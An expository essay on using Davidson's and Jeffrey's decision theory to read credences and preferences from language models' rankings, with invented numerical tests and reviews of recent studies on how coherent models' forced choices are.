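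An interpreter could easily mistake a ranking by string probability for a ranking by preference, because string probability is related to both credence and desirability. People mostly write what they believe, and they write a lot about things that matter to them, both welcome and unwelcome. A ranking by string probability could therefore agree fairly well with credence on one set of sentences and with desirability on another. The interpreter needs a test that doesn't depend on whether the ranking looks plausible.

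### The "or" test

The averaging condition provides a test of whether a ranking follows desirability or credence. If s and t are incompatible, differ in desirability and each have positive credence, a ranking by desirability places "s or t" between them. A ranking by credence places it above both, because the credences of incompatible sentences add up.

The numbers in the table are invented. An island has at most one ferry a day, and the agent would like to catch it at noon. Having no ferry would be worth −6 to her, which makes a tautology worth 0.

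| Sentence | Credence | Desirability | String probability, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry sails at noon | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| The ferry sails at six | 0.2 | −1 | 1 |
| The ferry sails at noon or the ferry sails at six | 0.7 | 2.57 | 0.005 |

The figure of 2.57 is (0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1) / 0.7. The last column follows from the chain rule, assuming "or the ferry sails at six" has a probability of 0.001 after the first sentence.

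String probability usually ranks a disjunction below both its parts. The disjunction can never outrank its first part, because a string of words is never more probable than the words it opens with. But it can outrank its second part. For example, "To be or not to be" is surely a more probable opening than "Not to be", so the disjunction falls between its parts, as desirability requires.

The researcher can avoid this by putting the less probable sentence first. "The ferry sails at six or the ferry sails at noon" can't be more probable than "The ferry sails at six", which is less probable than "The ferry sails at noon". So a ranking by sentence probability can't put the disjunction above either of them. Desirability and credence don't depend on the order of the parts, so a ranking by either would put both versions of the disjunction in the same place.

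Even this guarantee applies only to openings. If the researcher scores complete sentences with their full stops, a disjunction can be more probable than its first disjunct. After "It's now", a writer is more likely to continue with "or never" than to stop. Suppose a full stop has a probability of 0.01 there, while "or never" has a probability of 0.05 and is followed by a full stop half the time. Then "It's now or never." is two and a half times as probable as "It's now." It is probably also more probable than "It's never." A ranking by credence could also put the disjunction above both disjuncts, so a researcher who saw only the ranking of these three sentences would think it showed credences.

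Correcting for length creates another problem. Suppose two four-token sentences have log probabilities of −16 and −24, averaging −4 and −6 per token. Join them with "or", which has a log probability of −3, and assume the second sentence is as probable after the first as it was alone. The disjunction has a total of −43 over nine tokens, an average of −4.78. This falls between the averages of the two parts, as the test for desirability requires, but it does so because an average over a long text tends to fall between the averages over its pieces. The average weights the parts by their number of tokens, whereas Jeffrey's theory weights them by credence.

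If the second sentence repeats most of the words of the first, as in the ferry example, it will be much easier to predict. Its log probability might rise from −24 to −8. The disjunction then averages −3 and ranks above both parts, as it would if ranked by credence. So the researcher should test several versions of the disjunction, changing the order of the parts and the wording ("at noon or at six", "at six or at noon"), and check that its rank stays the same.

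A ranking of sentences by how good they are as replies may also put an "or" sentence between its two parts. If a passenger asks when the ferry sails and the model doesn't know, "at noon or at six" is a better reply than either time alone. But if the model knows it sails at noon, "at noon or at six" is worse than "at noon" and better than "at six". This order therefore doesn't show that the model would rather have the sentences true. The hospital example is a better way to tell whether the model is ranking good replies or welcome facts.

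### The tautology test

A second test uses a sentence, its negation and a tautology. Suppose someone's garden needs rain, and their credence that it is raining is 0.2. With invented values, as before, ranking the three sentences by each of the three quantities gives three different orders.

| Ranking by | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | It is raining or it is not raining (1) | It is not raining (0.8) | It is raining (0.2) |
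| Desirability | It is raining (4) | It is raining or it is not raining (0) | It is not raining (−1) |
| String probability, per billion | It is raining (40) | It is not raining (3) | It is raining or it is not raining (0.0001) |

Ranking by credence always puts the tautology "It is raining or it is not raining" at the top, because the agent is certain of it. Ranking by desirability never puts it below both "It is raining" and "It is not raining". Ranking by string probability easily can, because writers rarely have a reason to state the tautology. String probability also puts "It is raining" above "It is not raining", even though at most times in most places it isn't raining, because people are more likely to remark on rain than on its absence.

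Comparing several tautologies gives a sharper test. An agent is certain of all of them and indifferent to them, so they must rank equally by credence and by desirability. Their probabilities as text can differ widely. "It is what it is" is a cliché, while "Either seven llamas are asleep or it is not the case that seven llamas are asleep" has probably never appeared before. The score that averages over tokens would also fail this test. It might place "It is raining or it is not raining" between its two parts, but nothing about averaging makes all tautologies score the same.

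### Good things to say

Reward models, which score replies to a prompt, come closer to preference because developers train them on people's choices, but those choices were between replies. Christian and colleagues asked their ten reward models about the best and worst things ever, as well as the greatest, and had them score every token as an answer. If the scores measured how good the named things were, the order for the worst thing should roughly reverse the order for the best. But many tokens scored badly on both questions because they were poor answers to anything. A few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible", which are sensible ways of avoiding either question.

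Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts with votes from users of the website EloEverything. The voters put "Universe" first and "Breathing" about sixteenth. The reward models placed them about 320th on average and gave the top places to answers such as "Unconditional love" and "Imagination". These are more natural answers when someone asks what the greatest thing ever is, even from a person who would give up imagination before breathing. The gap also resembles reporting bias, since people seldom write about how much they value breathing. The reward models also ranked "Black people" thousands of places lower than the voters did. Christian and colleagues think this probably comes from training data in which the names of minority groups appear disproportionately often in replies that raters rejected. If so, the low score reflects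 the replies in which the words appeared and doesn't show what the raters thought of Black people.

A reward model's scores may partly reflect how common a word is. In the same study, more frequent words got significantly higher scores in all ten models when the question was about the best thing, in eight when it was about the greatest, and in seven when it was about the worst. This might be because positive words are more common in English, so the study controlled for how positive each word was. The effect then remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst", so the evidence for a general bias is uneven. Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect of frequency comes from the language model the reward model is built on.

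*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that, among reward models trained on the same data, those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about personal achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The base models' string probabilities already differed in the same way. So a reward model's ranking of replies still carries traces of what its base model was likely to say, which makes this kind of leak more plausible.

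Dividing the trained model's probability by the base model's is meant to remove the effect of how likely a word is to be said, but the log-ratio can rank rare tokens too high. Suppose training raises the probability of a useless fragment of code from one in a billion to one in a million, and that of "freedom" from 0.2 to 0.6. The log-ratios are 6.9 and 1.1, so the fragment ranks first even though both models would almost never produce it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* multiplies each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "freedom" a score of 0.44 and the fragment a score of almost 0. This weighting is a sensible way to find differences that show up in conversation, but it makes the score depend again on how likely the models are to say the word.

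The plain ratio has an interesting connection with desirability. Let p and q be the probabilities that the base model and the trained model give to a reply. The probability of producing one of two different replies, y or z, is the sum of their probabilities, so the ratio for "y or z" is

[q(y) + q(z)] / [p(y) + p(z)] = w × q(y)/p(y) + (1 − w) × q(z)/p(z),

where w = p(y) / [p(y) + p(z)]. This has exactly the form of the desirability axiom, with the base model's probabilities as credences. For the curt and courteous replies to a customer, the ratios were 0.595/0.8 = 0.74 and 0.405/0.2 = 2.03. The ratio for giving one or the other is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.03 = 1, and its logarithm is 0. Since the model had no third option, "The model replies curtly or courteously" was bound to be true, and it gets the number that Jeffrey gives to a tautology.

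The sentences ranked here are all about what the model does, such as "The model replies curtly". The ratio for giving one of two replies is also different from the ratio for a single reply that contains the word "or", and the formula guarantees nothing about the second ratio. So the log-ratio gives an orderly ranking of which replies training has favoured, but it doesn't directly measure whether those replies are true. The order also doesn't show that the trained model has preferences, because the formula holds for any two probability distributions that give positive probability to the same replies.

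### Is a forced choice only a likely continuation?

A forced-choice question is at least about which sentence the model prefers true, but the answer is still a token that is probable after the question. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that understanding language models requires considering the problem they were trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. On that view, the model might answer "A" simply because "A" usually follows questions of this kind.

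The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, makes this worry into an argument. He claims that finding the likeliest answer to a question about probability is a different task from judging the probability, and that a model which does the first can't be coherent. Suppose a model has learned to predict three sorts of answer about two incompatible events, A and B:

| Probability of this set of answers | A | B | A or B |
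|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. But if the researcher asks about each event separately and the model always gives its most likely answer, it will answer 30 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and 30 per cent for "A or B", since that last answer has a probability of 0.6. If the model bet accordingly, it would pay $30 for a bet that pays $100 if A happens and $40 for a similar bet on B. It would also sell a similar bet on "A or B" for $30, leaving it $40 down. If A or B happens, it wins $100 on one bet and pays $100 on another, and if neither happens, no money changes hands, so it loses $40 in every case.

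A person who was unsure which row was right would average them. She would give A 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21 per cent, B 25 per cent and "A or B" 46 per cent, the sum of the first two. Goldstein makes this comparison to show how a next-word predictor differs from a rational person. But a researcher who can read the probabilities of the model's answers can calculate the same averages, which are coherent even though the answers the model prints are not. So his example shows that taking the most likely answer is a bad way to measure credence, but not that there is no coherent credence to measure.

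Goldstein gives a similar argument about preferences. Suppose the model's answers reflect four possible orders of three actions. A, B, C has a probability of 0.4, and B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A have 0.2 each. Then the model ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, each with probability 0.6. Its preferences are circular, so anyone could take its money by charging it a little each time it exchanges one action for another it prefers. Goldstein thinks such a circle will appear whenever the model spreads its probability over enough orders.

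A model can be as uncertain as Goldstein supposes and still have a consistent ranking. For example, if A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in the economists' model of inconsistent choice, with Gumbel errors and a temperature of 1, all six orders are possible, and even the most likely has a probability of only 0.49. A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with probability 0.73, and A beats C with probability 0.88. These preferences can't form a circle, because the option with the higher utility is always more likely to win its pair. Whether real models have consistent rankings is an empirical question. Buchanan and Foster found transitivity at or near perfect when their twelve models chose between portfolios.

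If the model draws its answers at random instead of always giving the most likely one, individual answers will sometimes form a circle even with these utilities. Goldstein considers this worse. It may help someone trying to exploit the model, but it matters less to a researcher, who can do as Davidson and Marschak did and look for circles among the probabilities of the choices.

Goldstein's most general point, made with the ferry example, is that with "or" probabilities add up while expected values average out. This is a good reason not to read string probability or credence as desirability, but it doesn't apply to the probability that a model *chooses* an outcome. Suppose that the model's scores match the desirabilities in the ferry table and the researcher offers each ferry sentence against an unrelated one worth 1. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses "noon" with probability 0.95,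 "six" with probability 0.12 and "noon or six" with probability 0.83. All three numbers are next-token probabilities, and they satisfy the averaging condition. The probabilities that have to add up are those of answering "A" and "B" to the same question.

Goldstein's argument also rests on two assumptions. The first, which he calls semantic coherence, is that a model's answers to different questions reflect a single distribution over what the sentences mean. A model that treated "Is A true?" and "Is A or B true?" as unrelated could in principle give coherent answers by fixing the second answer to match the first. He thinks treating them as unrelated would make the model worse at predicting text, because people who accept A usually accept "A or B". The second assumption is that the model will be uncertain about questions of likelihood and preference. He argues that training discourages extreme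 predictions, and that text about these subjects is as varied as text about anything else. Both assumptions are reasonable as tendencies, but neither ensures that the uncertainty will take the form that produces a circle.

Goldstein has another objection, which does not depend on incoherence. People act because their beliefs and desires combine to make one option more attractive. A language model's output comes from its token probabilities, with no separate step where a desire plays a part, so he denies that anything inside the model has the role of a belief. He grants that a network could in principle develop credences and utilities internally and use them to set its token probabilities. A researcher can't tell from the ranking alone whether this has happened. But if the ranking behaves as desirability must, that is some evidence that a process in the model evaluates outcomes, because string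 probability doesn't generally behave this way.

### When the wrong reading looks right

Davidson thought an interpreter who detected the basic attitude in the wrong way would find out, because the theory would then yield nothing intelligible. In *What Thought Requires*, he compares the unified theory with the measurement of length. We assume that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. This assumption has no empirical content until we choose a way to compare rods. If the comparisons then broke the rule even once, we would not be justified in talking of lengths. He thought the rich structure of thought and meaning would necessarily lead the interpreter to a workable interpretation.

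For some wrong readings he was right. Suppose the researcher mistakes a ranking of credences for one of desirabilities, and puts the numbers into the formula for prob(s). If the model's credence that it is raining is 0.7, "It is raining" is 0.3 below the tautology and "It is not raining" is 0.7 below it. With the tautology at 0, the formula gives

prob(s) = (0 − (−0.7)) / (−0.3 − (−0.7)) = 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75.

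A credence must lie between 0 and 1. Starting from a credence p, the formula gives p / (2p − 1), which is more than 1 if p is above a half and less than 0 if p is below it. String probability can also produce impossible credences. If the two weather sentences score 3 and 1 above a tautology, the formula gives them credences of −0.5 and 1.5. In both cases, anyone applying the formula would see at once that something was wrong.

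Davidson's remark is less reassuring about mistakes that preserve the structure. If the researcher treats "or" as a choice between replies, the ratio of two models' probabilities automatically obeys the desirability axiom. If she overlooked this, she would get orderly credences and desirabilities and mistakenly think she had found out what the model prefers true.

Likely continuations can also produce a ranking with the right structure by imitating someone whose preferences have that structure. Suppose a base model is continuing an interview with a farmer in a drought, and the interviewer asks whether he would rather it rained tomorrow or stayed dry. The most likely answer is that he wants rain. A model that predicted him well enough would rank a tautology between rain and no rain, and "rain in the morning or rain in the afternoon" between its two parts. If the interview were with a couple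 planning an outdoor wedding, the same model would rank rain last. Both rankings would pass the tests. In each interview, the most likely answer would also express a preference that a sentence be true, but the preference would belong to the person in the text.

Goldstein makes a related distinction between an agent that belongs to the model and one that belongs to the context, meaning a single conversation. He draws on work by Shanahan and colleagues, who suggest that a chatbot plays different characters in response to different prompts. The model's earlier answers in a conversation are part of its input, so Goldstein thinks its later answers could be consistent with them. It could then have coherent preferences within one conversation and different ones in the next. Developers train an assistant to behave like one character, so its rankings may vary less than a base model's, but the researcher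 would have to check this.

She also has to settle whose preferences the ranking expresses before she calculates anything, because Davidson's formulas combine the places of s, not-s and a tautology in one agent's ranking. If the farmer supplied the value of rain and the couple supplied the value of a dry day, both sentences would rank above the tautology. The result would look as incoherent as a ranking by string probability, even though each speaker was consistent.

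## Are models' stated preferences coherent enough for the method?

Davidson's formulas turn a ranking into credences and desirabilities only if the ranking is coherent. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how coherent language models' forced choices are. The models do fairly well on transitivity. There are hardly any results for the conditions on "or", "not" and tautologies, which Davidson's method relies on most.

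### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues put their 500 outcomes to 18 open models and five closed ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which represents how much the model's valuation of x wavers, and assumed that the probability of choosing x over y is

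P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

The function Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1.5 and a kayak 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6. The square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model picks the parrot 84 per cent of the time. With standard deviations three times as large, it would pick the parrot only 63 per cent of the time.

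If the fitted utilities describe a real ordering, they should predict choices left out of the fitting. Their predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Mazeika and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with other labels and phrasings, and with the questions placed in the middle of long software logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

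The researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely the model's preferences were to be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would be circular a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are circular. The figure was below 1 per cent for the largest models. Davidson and Marschak's students made circular choices in about 14 per cent of their sets, but the comparison favours the models. The students chose once between small wagers designed to leave the choice uncertain, while the models' figures come from repeated answers about outcomes that range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

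In 2024 one could still reasonably say that many models had circular preferences. *Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), reviews the early tests. Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that models departed from rational choice, though later generations did so less. In 2025 Chadwick and colleagues could still exploit intransitive orderings to take money from models. But the early evidence was mixed. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods in 2023, its choices were more consistent than those of people in similar experiments. Mazeika and colleagues found that circular preferences become rare as models become more capable, which makes it hard to treat circularity as a general defect of language models.

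Whether a model reasons before it answers also matters. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that wrote out their thinking first satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once, which often failed. Forced-choice studies usually ask for a single letter straight away, so they may understate how coherent a model can be. The researcher then has to decide whether to use the model's immediate ranking or the one it gives after reasoning. A person's considered preferences may also differ from his first reactions, but Davidson's interpreter can at least see what he goes on to do.

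### Lotteries and election results

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a model values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. For example, they compared the utility of a gamble with equal chances of $100 and $0 with the average of the utilities of $100 and $0. The gap was smaller for more capable models.

Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend when the odds were unstated, which is closer to what Davidson's method needs. "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is true if any one of several candidates wins, so it works as a long disjunction of incompatible sentences. By the desirability axiom, its utility should be the average of the utilities of the individual victories, weighted by the model's credence in each. The measured utility was roughly equal to such an average. Across models, the error fell as the MMLU score rose, with a correlation of about −0.68.

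This is the closest these studies come to testing the desirability axiom, but it falls short in three ways. The sentence contains no "or", so the result doesn't show how the model treats the word. Calculating the average also requires a probability for each candidate to be supplied in advance, whereas Davidson's interpreter is supposed to work them out from the ranking. And a small average error doesn't rule out sentences that rank above or below all the ways they could come true.

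Another experiment supports the idea that a model's beliefs affect its ranking. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two final outcomes. In one, the good outcome had a 70 per cent chance of following the first starting point and a 20 per cent chance of following the second. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting points should be worth 7 and 2. The utilities of more capable models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers assumed unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. So the models seem to value a situation partly for the outcomes they expect from it, as Jeffrey's theory requires.

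### Ties and gaps

A forced choice has no option for indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" regardless of their order, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret these answers as expressing indifference. In support, they show that counting such cases as an even split makes the fitted utilities predict other choices much better.

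That evidence shows that the two outcomes are usually close in value, but not that they are equal. A strong leaning towards one label can hide a real preference from a researcher who only counts answers. This is a problem for Davidson's interpreter, who needs ties both to find the word for "not" and to compare credences. Economists may not mind, since little depends on a choice between two things of nearly equal value.

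A false tie therefore produces a false credence. Suppose the tautology is worth 0, s and t are each worth 1, and their negations are worth −1 and −2 respectively. The formula gives a credence of 1/2 in s and 2/3 in t. If the model's tendency to choose "A" hides the difference between the negations, the interpreter will conclude that the credences are equal.

A forced choice also can't show that a model lacks a preference altogether. Jeffrey's theory requires completeness, meaning that for any two sentences the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness in larger models as a sign of completeness. But a model that must reply "A" or "B" will always appear to have a preference, even between things it can't compare.

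A researcher can try to distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences by improving one of the options slightly. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between a kayak and a horse. If it is indifferent and values $10, it should prefer a kayak and $10 to the horse. If it values $10 but still splits evenly, it probably had no settled comparison between the two. The researcher would need to read the model's scores, because counting answers might miss the effect of such a small improvement.

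A language model can't paddle a kayak, so when asked about receiving one, it may answer as a person would. Mazeika and colleagues changed that person by beginning some prompts with a line such as "You are Joe Biden", then fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. So one line of text can replace one ranking with another, as with the farmer and the wedding couple.

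### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested a narrower set of preferences in more detail. They had twelve models choose between portfolios with expected returns of 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations of 10 to 55 per cent. None reasoned before answering.

In questions about return and risk, all twelve models gave the higher probability every time to a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the other. As Buchanan and Foster changed a bad portfolio step by step into a good one, the models switched from rejecting it to choosing it. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for four models. Buchanan and Foster's discussion gives the lowest score as 0.957, but their table lists 0.857 for Haiku.

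Tak and colleagues judged the coherence of models that answer immediately much less favorably. The difference may come from the questions. Each portfolio is described by two numbers, and a model that compares them sensibly will rarely have circular preferences. Tak and colleagues asked some questions that left more room for interpretation. They also tested independence, which requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble.

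The portfolio choices also fitted a simple formula. Buchanan and Foster estimated a value for each portfolio of

V = μ − β × (μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. All twelve models had a positive β, but it ranged from 0.0031 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.0114 for one from Mistral. Offered a return of 5 with a standard deviation of 10, or a return of 8 with a standard deviation of 30, a model with the lower figure would take the riskier portfolio, worth 5.0 to it against 4.6. A model with the higher figure would value the two at −3.0 and 3.6 and take the safer one. For the open models, the formula explained between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in the scores.

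Since μ² + σ² is the average of the squared return, V is the average of x − βx² over the portfolio's possible returns x. A model that followed the formula exactly would value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as Jeffrey's theory requires. However, these gambles come with stated statistics, unlike the sentences that Davidson's interpreter starts with.

The models did badly when only the presentation changed. Buchanan and Foster asked each model to choose between two identical copies of each of 170 portfolios and scored how evenly it divided its probability, from 0 for always choosing the same position to 1 for an even split. The smaller Llama 3.1 scored best, at 0.836, or a split of roughly 58 to 42. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Replacing "A" and "B" with other labels made no meaningful difference, so an option's position seems to matter more than its label. All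 but one of the open models favoured whichever option came first.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and on risk shouldn't have changed the odds between the original two, but it did for every model. The scores ran from 0.920 for the smaller Llama to 0.122 for Gemma 4. If every comparison were alike, a score of 0.122 would mean the odds between the first two portfolios had shifted by a factor of about 15.

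Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't. This instability matters less for Davidson's method, because his interpreter uses only the order and ignores how firmly the speaker chooses. But it is a problem for a researcher who treats the gap between two scores as a distance in desirability, and for anyone comparing sentences that nearly tie, because a change in strength can reverse their order.

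### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Davidson took preferring one sentence true to another as his basic attitude, rather than holding a sentence true, partly because preference is connected with action. If a model's answers to forced choices had no bearing on anything else it did, we would have less reason to call them preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.6 Plus, in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. They fitted each model separately in four areas. Three concerned lives saved, of people of various religions, people of various countries and animals of various species, and the fourth concerned government policies. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and never below 0.889. Numbers of lives probably made some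 choices easy to predict, since a model that always preferred the larger number would often be predictable. But the average for policies, where that shortcut isn't available, was still 0.921.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told each model that its work was for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which didn't see the promised outcome, judged which piece of writing was better.

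Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, within the range expected by chance. Zhou and Ackerman also looked separately at each of the 28 combinations of model and task and found no reliable advantage in any of them. Larger differences in utility didn't produce an advantage, nor did letting the models reason before writing the essays.

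Zhou and Ackerman's results count against two objections, that the models were already doing their best and that the judges couldn't tell good work from slightly better work. When the models were urged to make an effort, the result beat the ordinary version in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped.

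Another objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. In Jeffrey's theory, a promised outcome affects the desirability of writing well only if the agent thinks that writing well makes the outcome more likely. If a good essay raises the chance of funding by 0.2, an outcome worth 10 adds 2 to the value of writing it. If the agent thinks the competition is imaginary, the outcome adds nothing. Zhou and Ackerman found that the models wrote worse when the prize was something harmful, with the harmful version winning only 40.5 per cent of the time, so the promised outcome can affect the writing. But the models' safety training may have taught them to hold back whenever harm comes up, whether or not they believe it will happen.

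Other kinds of behaviour may follow the preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found in 2026 that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. In these cases the model is still saying which thing it favours, so the evidence that preferences affect what models say is much stronger than the evidence that they affect how hard models try.

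### Costs that models state and costs that they act on

A researcher could ask a model what it values instead of inferring it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models say they value with what they do. The study gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate session, it stated the probability of the illness.

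Yamin and colleagues then looked for the losses that best explained the decisions. Suppose a model assigns a 0.2 probability to a patient being ill. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed illness has a loss of 10, diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If a missed illness has a loss of only 3, ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.6 and becomes the better choice. So if we know the probability, we can infer something about the losses from the decision.

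The costs inferred in this way, together with the stated probabilities, matched between 61 and 82 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The costs that the models reported themselves matched between 24 and 60 per cent. The models tended to rate a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The inferred costs had an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the decisions. But the gap is large, and for three of the four models the reported costs matched less than 60 per cent of decisions whichever way the models were asked.

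Yamin and colleagues also told the models the probability of illness before asking them to decide. The decisions became more consistent, with matches of 85 to 100 per cent, but the inferred costs also changed. The models behaved as if deferring a decision were worse than before. This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate.

In the coffee example, Davidson's interpreter assumed that the man wanted coffee as much after he saw the pot as before, and attributed the whole change in his ranking to his credence. If drawing a model's attention to a probability also changes what it acts as if it values, she can't separate its credences from its values so easily. Yamin and colleagues tried to predict the benefit of supplying accurate probabilities. When they held the costs fixed, the correlation between predicted and actual benefit was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they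 used the costs inferred after supplying the probabilities, but those costs came from the same decisions they were trying to predict.

### What passing a test would prove

Andrews explains that if a model's choices pass every test of coherence, then by theorems like Bolker and Jeffrey's, the model behaves as if it has some objective, such as a set of credences and desirabilities. But passing doesn't show what the objective is or whether it's a good one. Buchanan and Foster demonstrated this by training the smaller Llama to follow two attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and one cautious. Its choices closely matched each target.

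Andrews recommends theorems that apply to a finite set of choices, because an experimenter never has more than that. Some conditions, such as continuity, place no restriction on a finite set. Of his three examples, the closest to Davidson's aim is a result of Echenique and Saito (2015). An agent buys securities that each pay out in one state of the world, at varying prices. If the securities for rain and sun cost the same and she buys more of the one for rain, she must think rain is more likely. The theorem gives the exact condition under which one set of credences and one risk-averse utility function for money explain all her purchases. An experimenter can then derive both belief and desire from choices, as Davidson wanted, but the agent has to understand descriptions of states, prices and payments.

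A researcher can apply the same idea to Jeffrey's theory on a small scale. Three mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case give seven consistent sentences, up to logical equivalence. She can have the model rank all seven, then have a computer search for credences and desirabilities that would produce that order. If none exist, the ranking is incoherent by Jeffrey's standard, even if it contains no cycles.

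### Conditions tested so far

The table compares what Jeffrey's theory requires of a ranking with the evidence from these studies.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two sentences, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Mazeika and colleagues found larger models more decisive, but forced choices can't reveal a gap |
| Transitivity | No circles | Under 1% circular in the largest models of Mazeika and colleagues; scores of 0.857 to 1.000 for Buchanan and Foster; better with reasoning for Tak and colleagues |
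| Averaging over disjunctions | If s and t are incompatible, "s or t" never ranks above both or below both | None of the studies cited here tests this with "or"; the lotteries of Mazeika and colleagues come closest |
| Indifference between logical equivalents | "s or t" ranks level with "t or s", and s with not-not-s | None of the studies cited here tests this |
| Tautology rule | s and not-s never both rank above a tautology, or both below it | None of the studies cited here tests this |

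These studies also don't test impartiality, the condition Jeffrey needed to compare credences. Mazeika and colleagues' checks with translations and typing errors give some evidence about whether models rank logically equivalent sentences equally, since a model that ranked outcomes differently in French would probably fail to do so. But those checks don't cover equivalent sentences that differ in their use of "not" or "or".

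The method may also have trouble with credences. When Tak and colleagues offered a small Qwen model a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning or an equivalent bet with unknown odds, it strongly preferred the known odds. Suppose a ball is drawn from a bag of red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a model prefers the known odds both to a bet on red and to a bet on black. Its choices would imply that its credences in red and in black are both below a half, although they should sum to one. Many people have the same preference, which causes the same problem for the theory.

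None of these studies tested the most capable models of autumn 2026. Zhou and Ackerman left them out because of the cost, and Buchanan and Foster studied only models that don't reason before answering. Since coherence has tended to improve with capability, the newest models probably do at least as well on transitivity, but this is a guess.

### A test for "or", "not" and tautologies

The missing tests would be easy to run. The researcher needs facts that the model can't control, so that "or" doesn't suggest a choice, and can't already know, so that its credences aren't close to 0 or 1. She could start every question by saying that a vaccine trial will report tomorrow and may show that the vaccine works, show that it is useless, or be inconclusive. She would then place these nine sentences in the model's ranking.

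| Sentence | Where it should rank |
|---|---|
| The trial shows that the vaccine works. | High |
| The trial shows that the vaccine is useless. | Low |
| The trial shows that the vaccine works, or it shows that it is useless. | Between the two sentences above |
| The trial shows that the vaccine is useless, or it shows that it works. | Level with the previous sentence |
| It is not the case that the trial shows that the vaccine works. | Below a tautology |
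| It is not the case that the trial does not show that the vaccine works. | Level with the first sentence |
| The trial shows that the vaccine works, or it does not show that. | Between the first sentence and its negation |
| It snows in Oslo tomorrow, or it does not. | Level with the previous sentence |
| The trial shows that the vaccine works, and it snows in Oslo tomorrow or it does not. | Level with the first sentence |

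The model might treat the question as a logic puzzle if asked to compare these sentences directly with each other. It would be safer to compare each one with about 20 unrelated outcomes of known rank, such as "A famous athlete sets a new world record", and infer its rank from the results. The researcher should ask every question with the options in both orders, as Buchanan and Foster did, and in several wordings, such as "Which would you rather were true?" and "Which of these would be better news?" With five wordings, nine sentences need 9 × 20 × 2 × 5 = 1,800 questions. Fifty scenarios would need 90,000, each with a one-letter answer.

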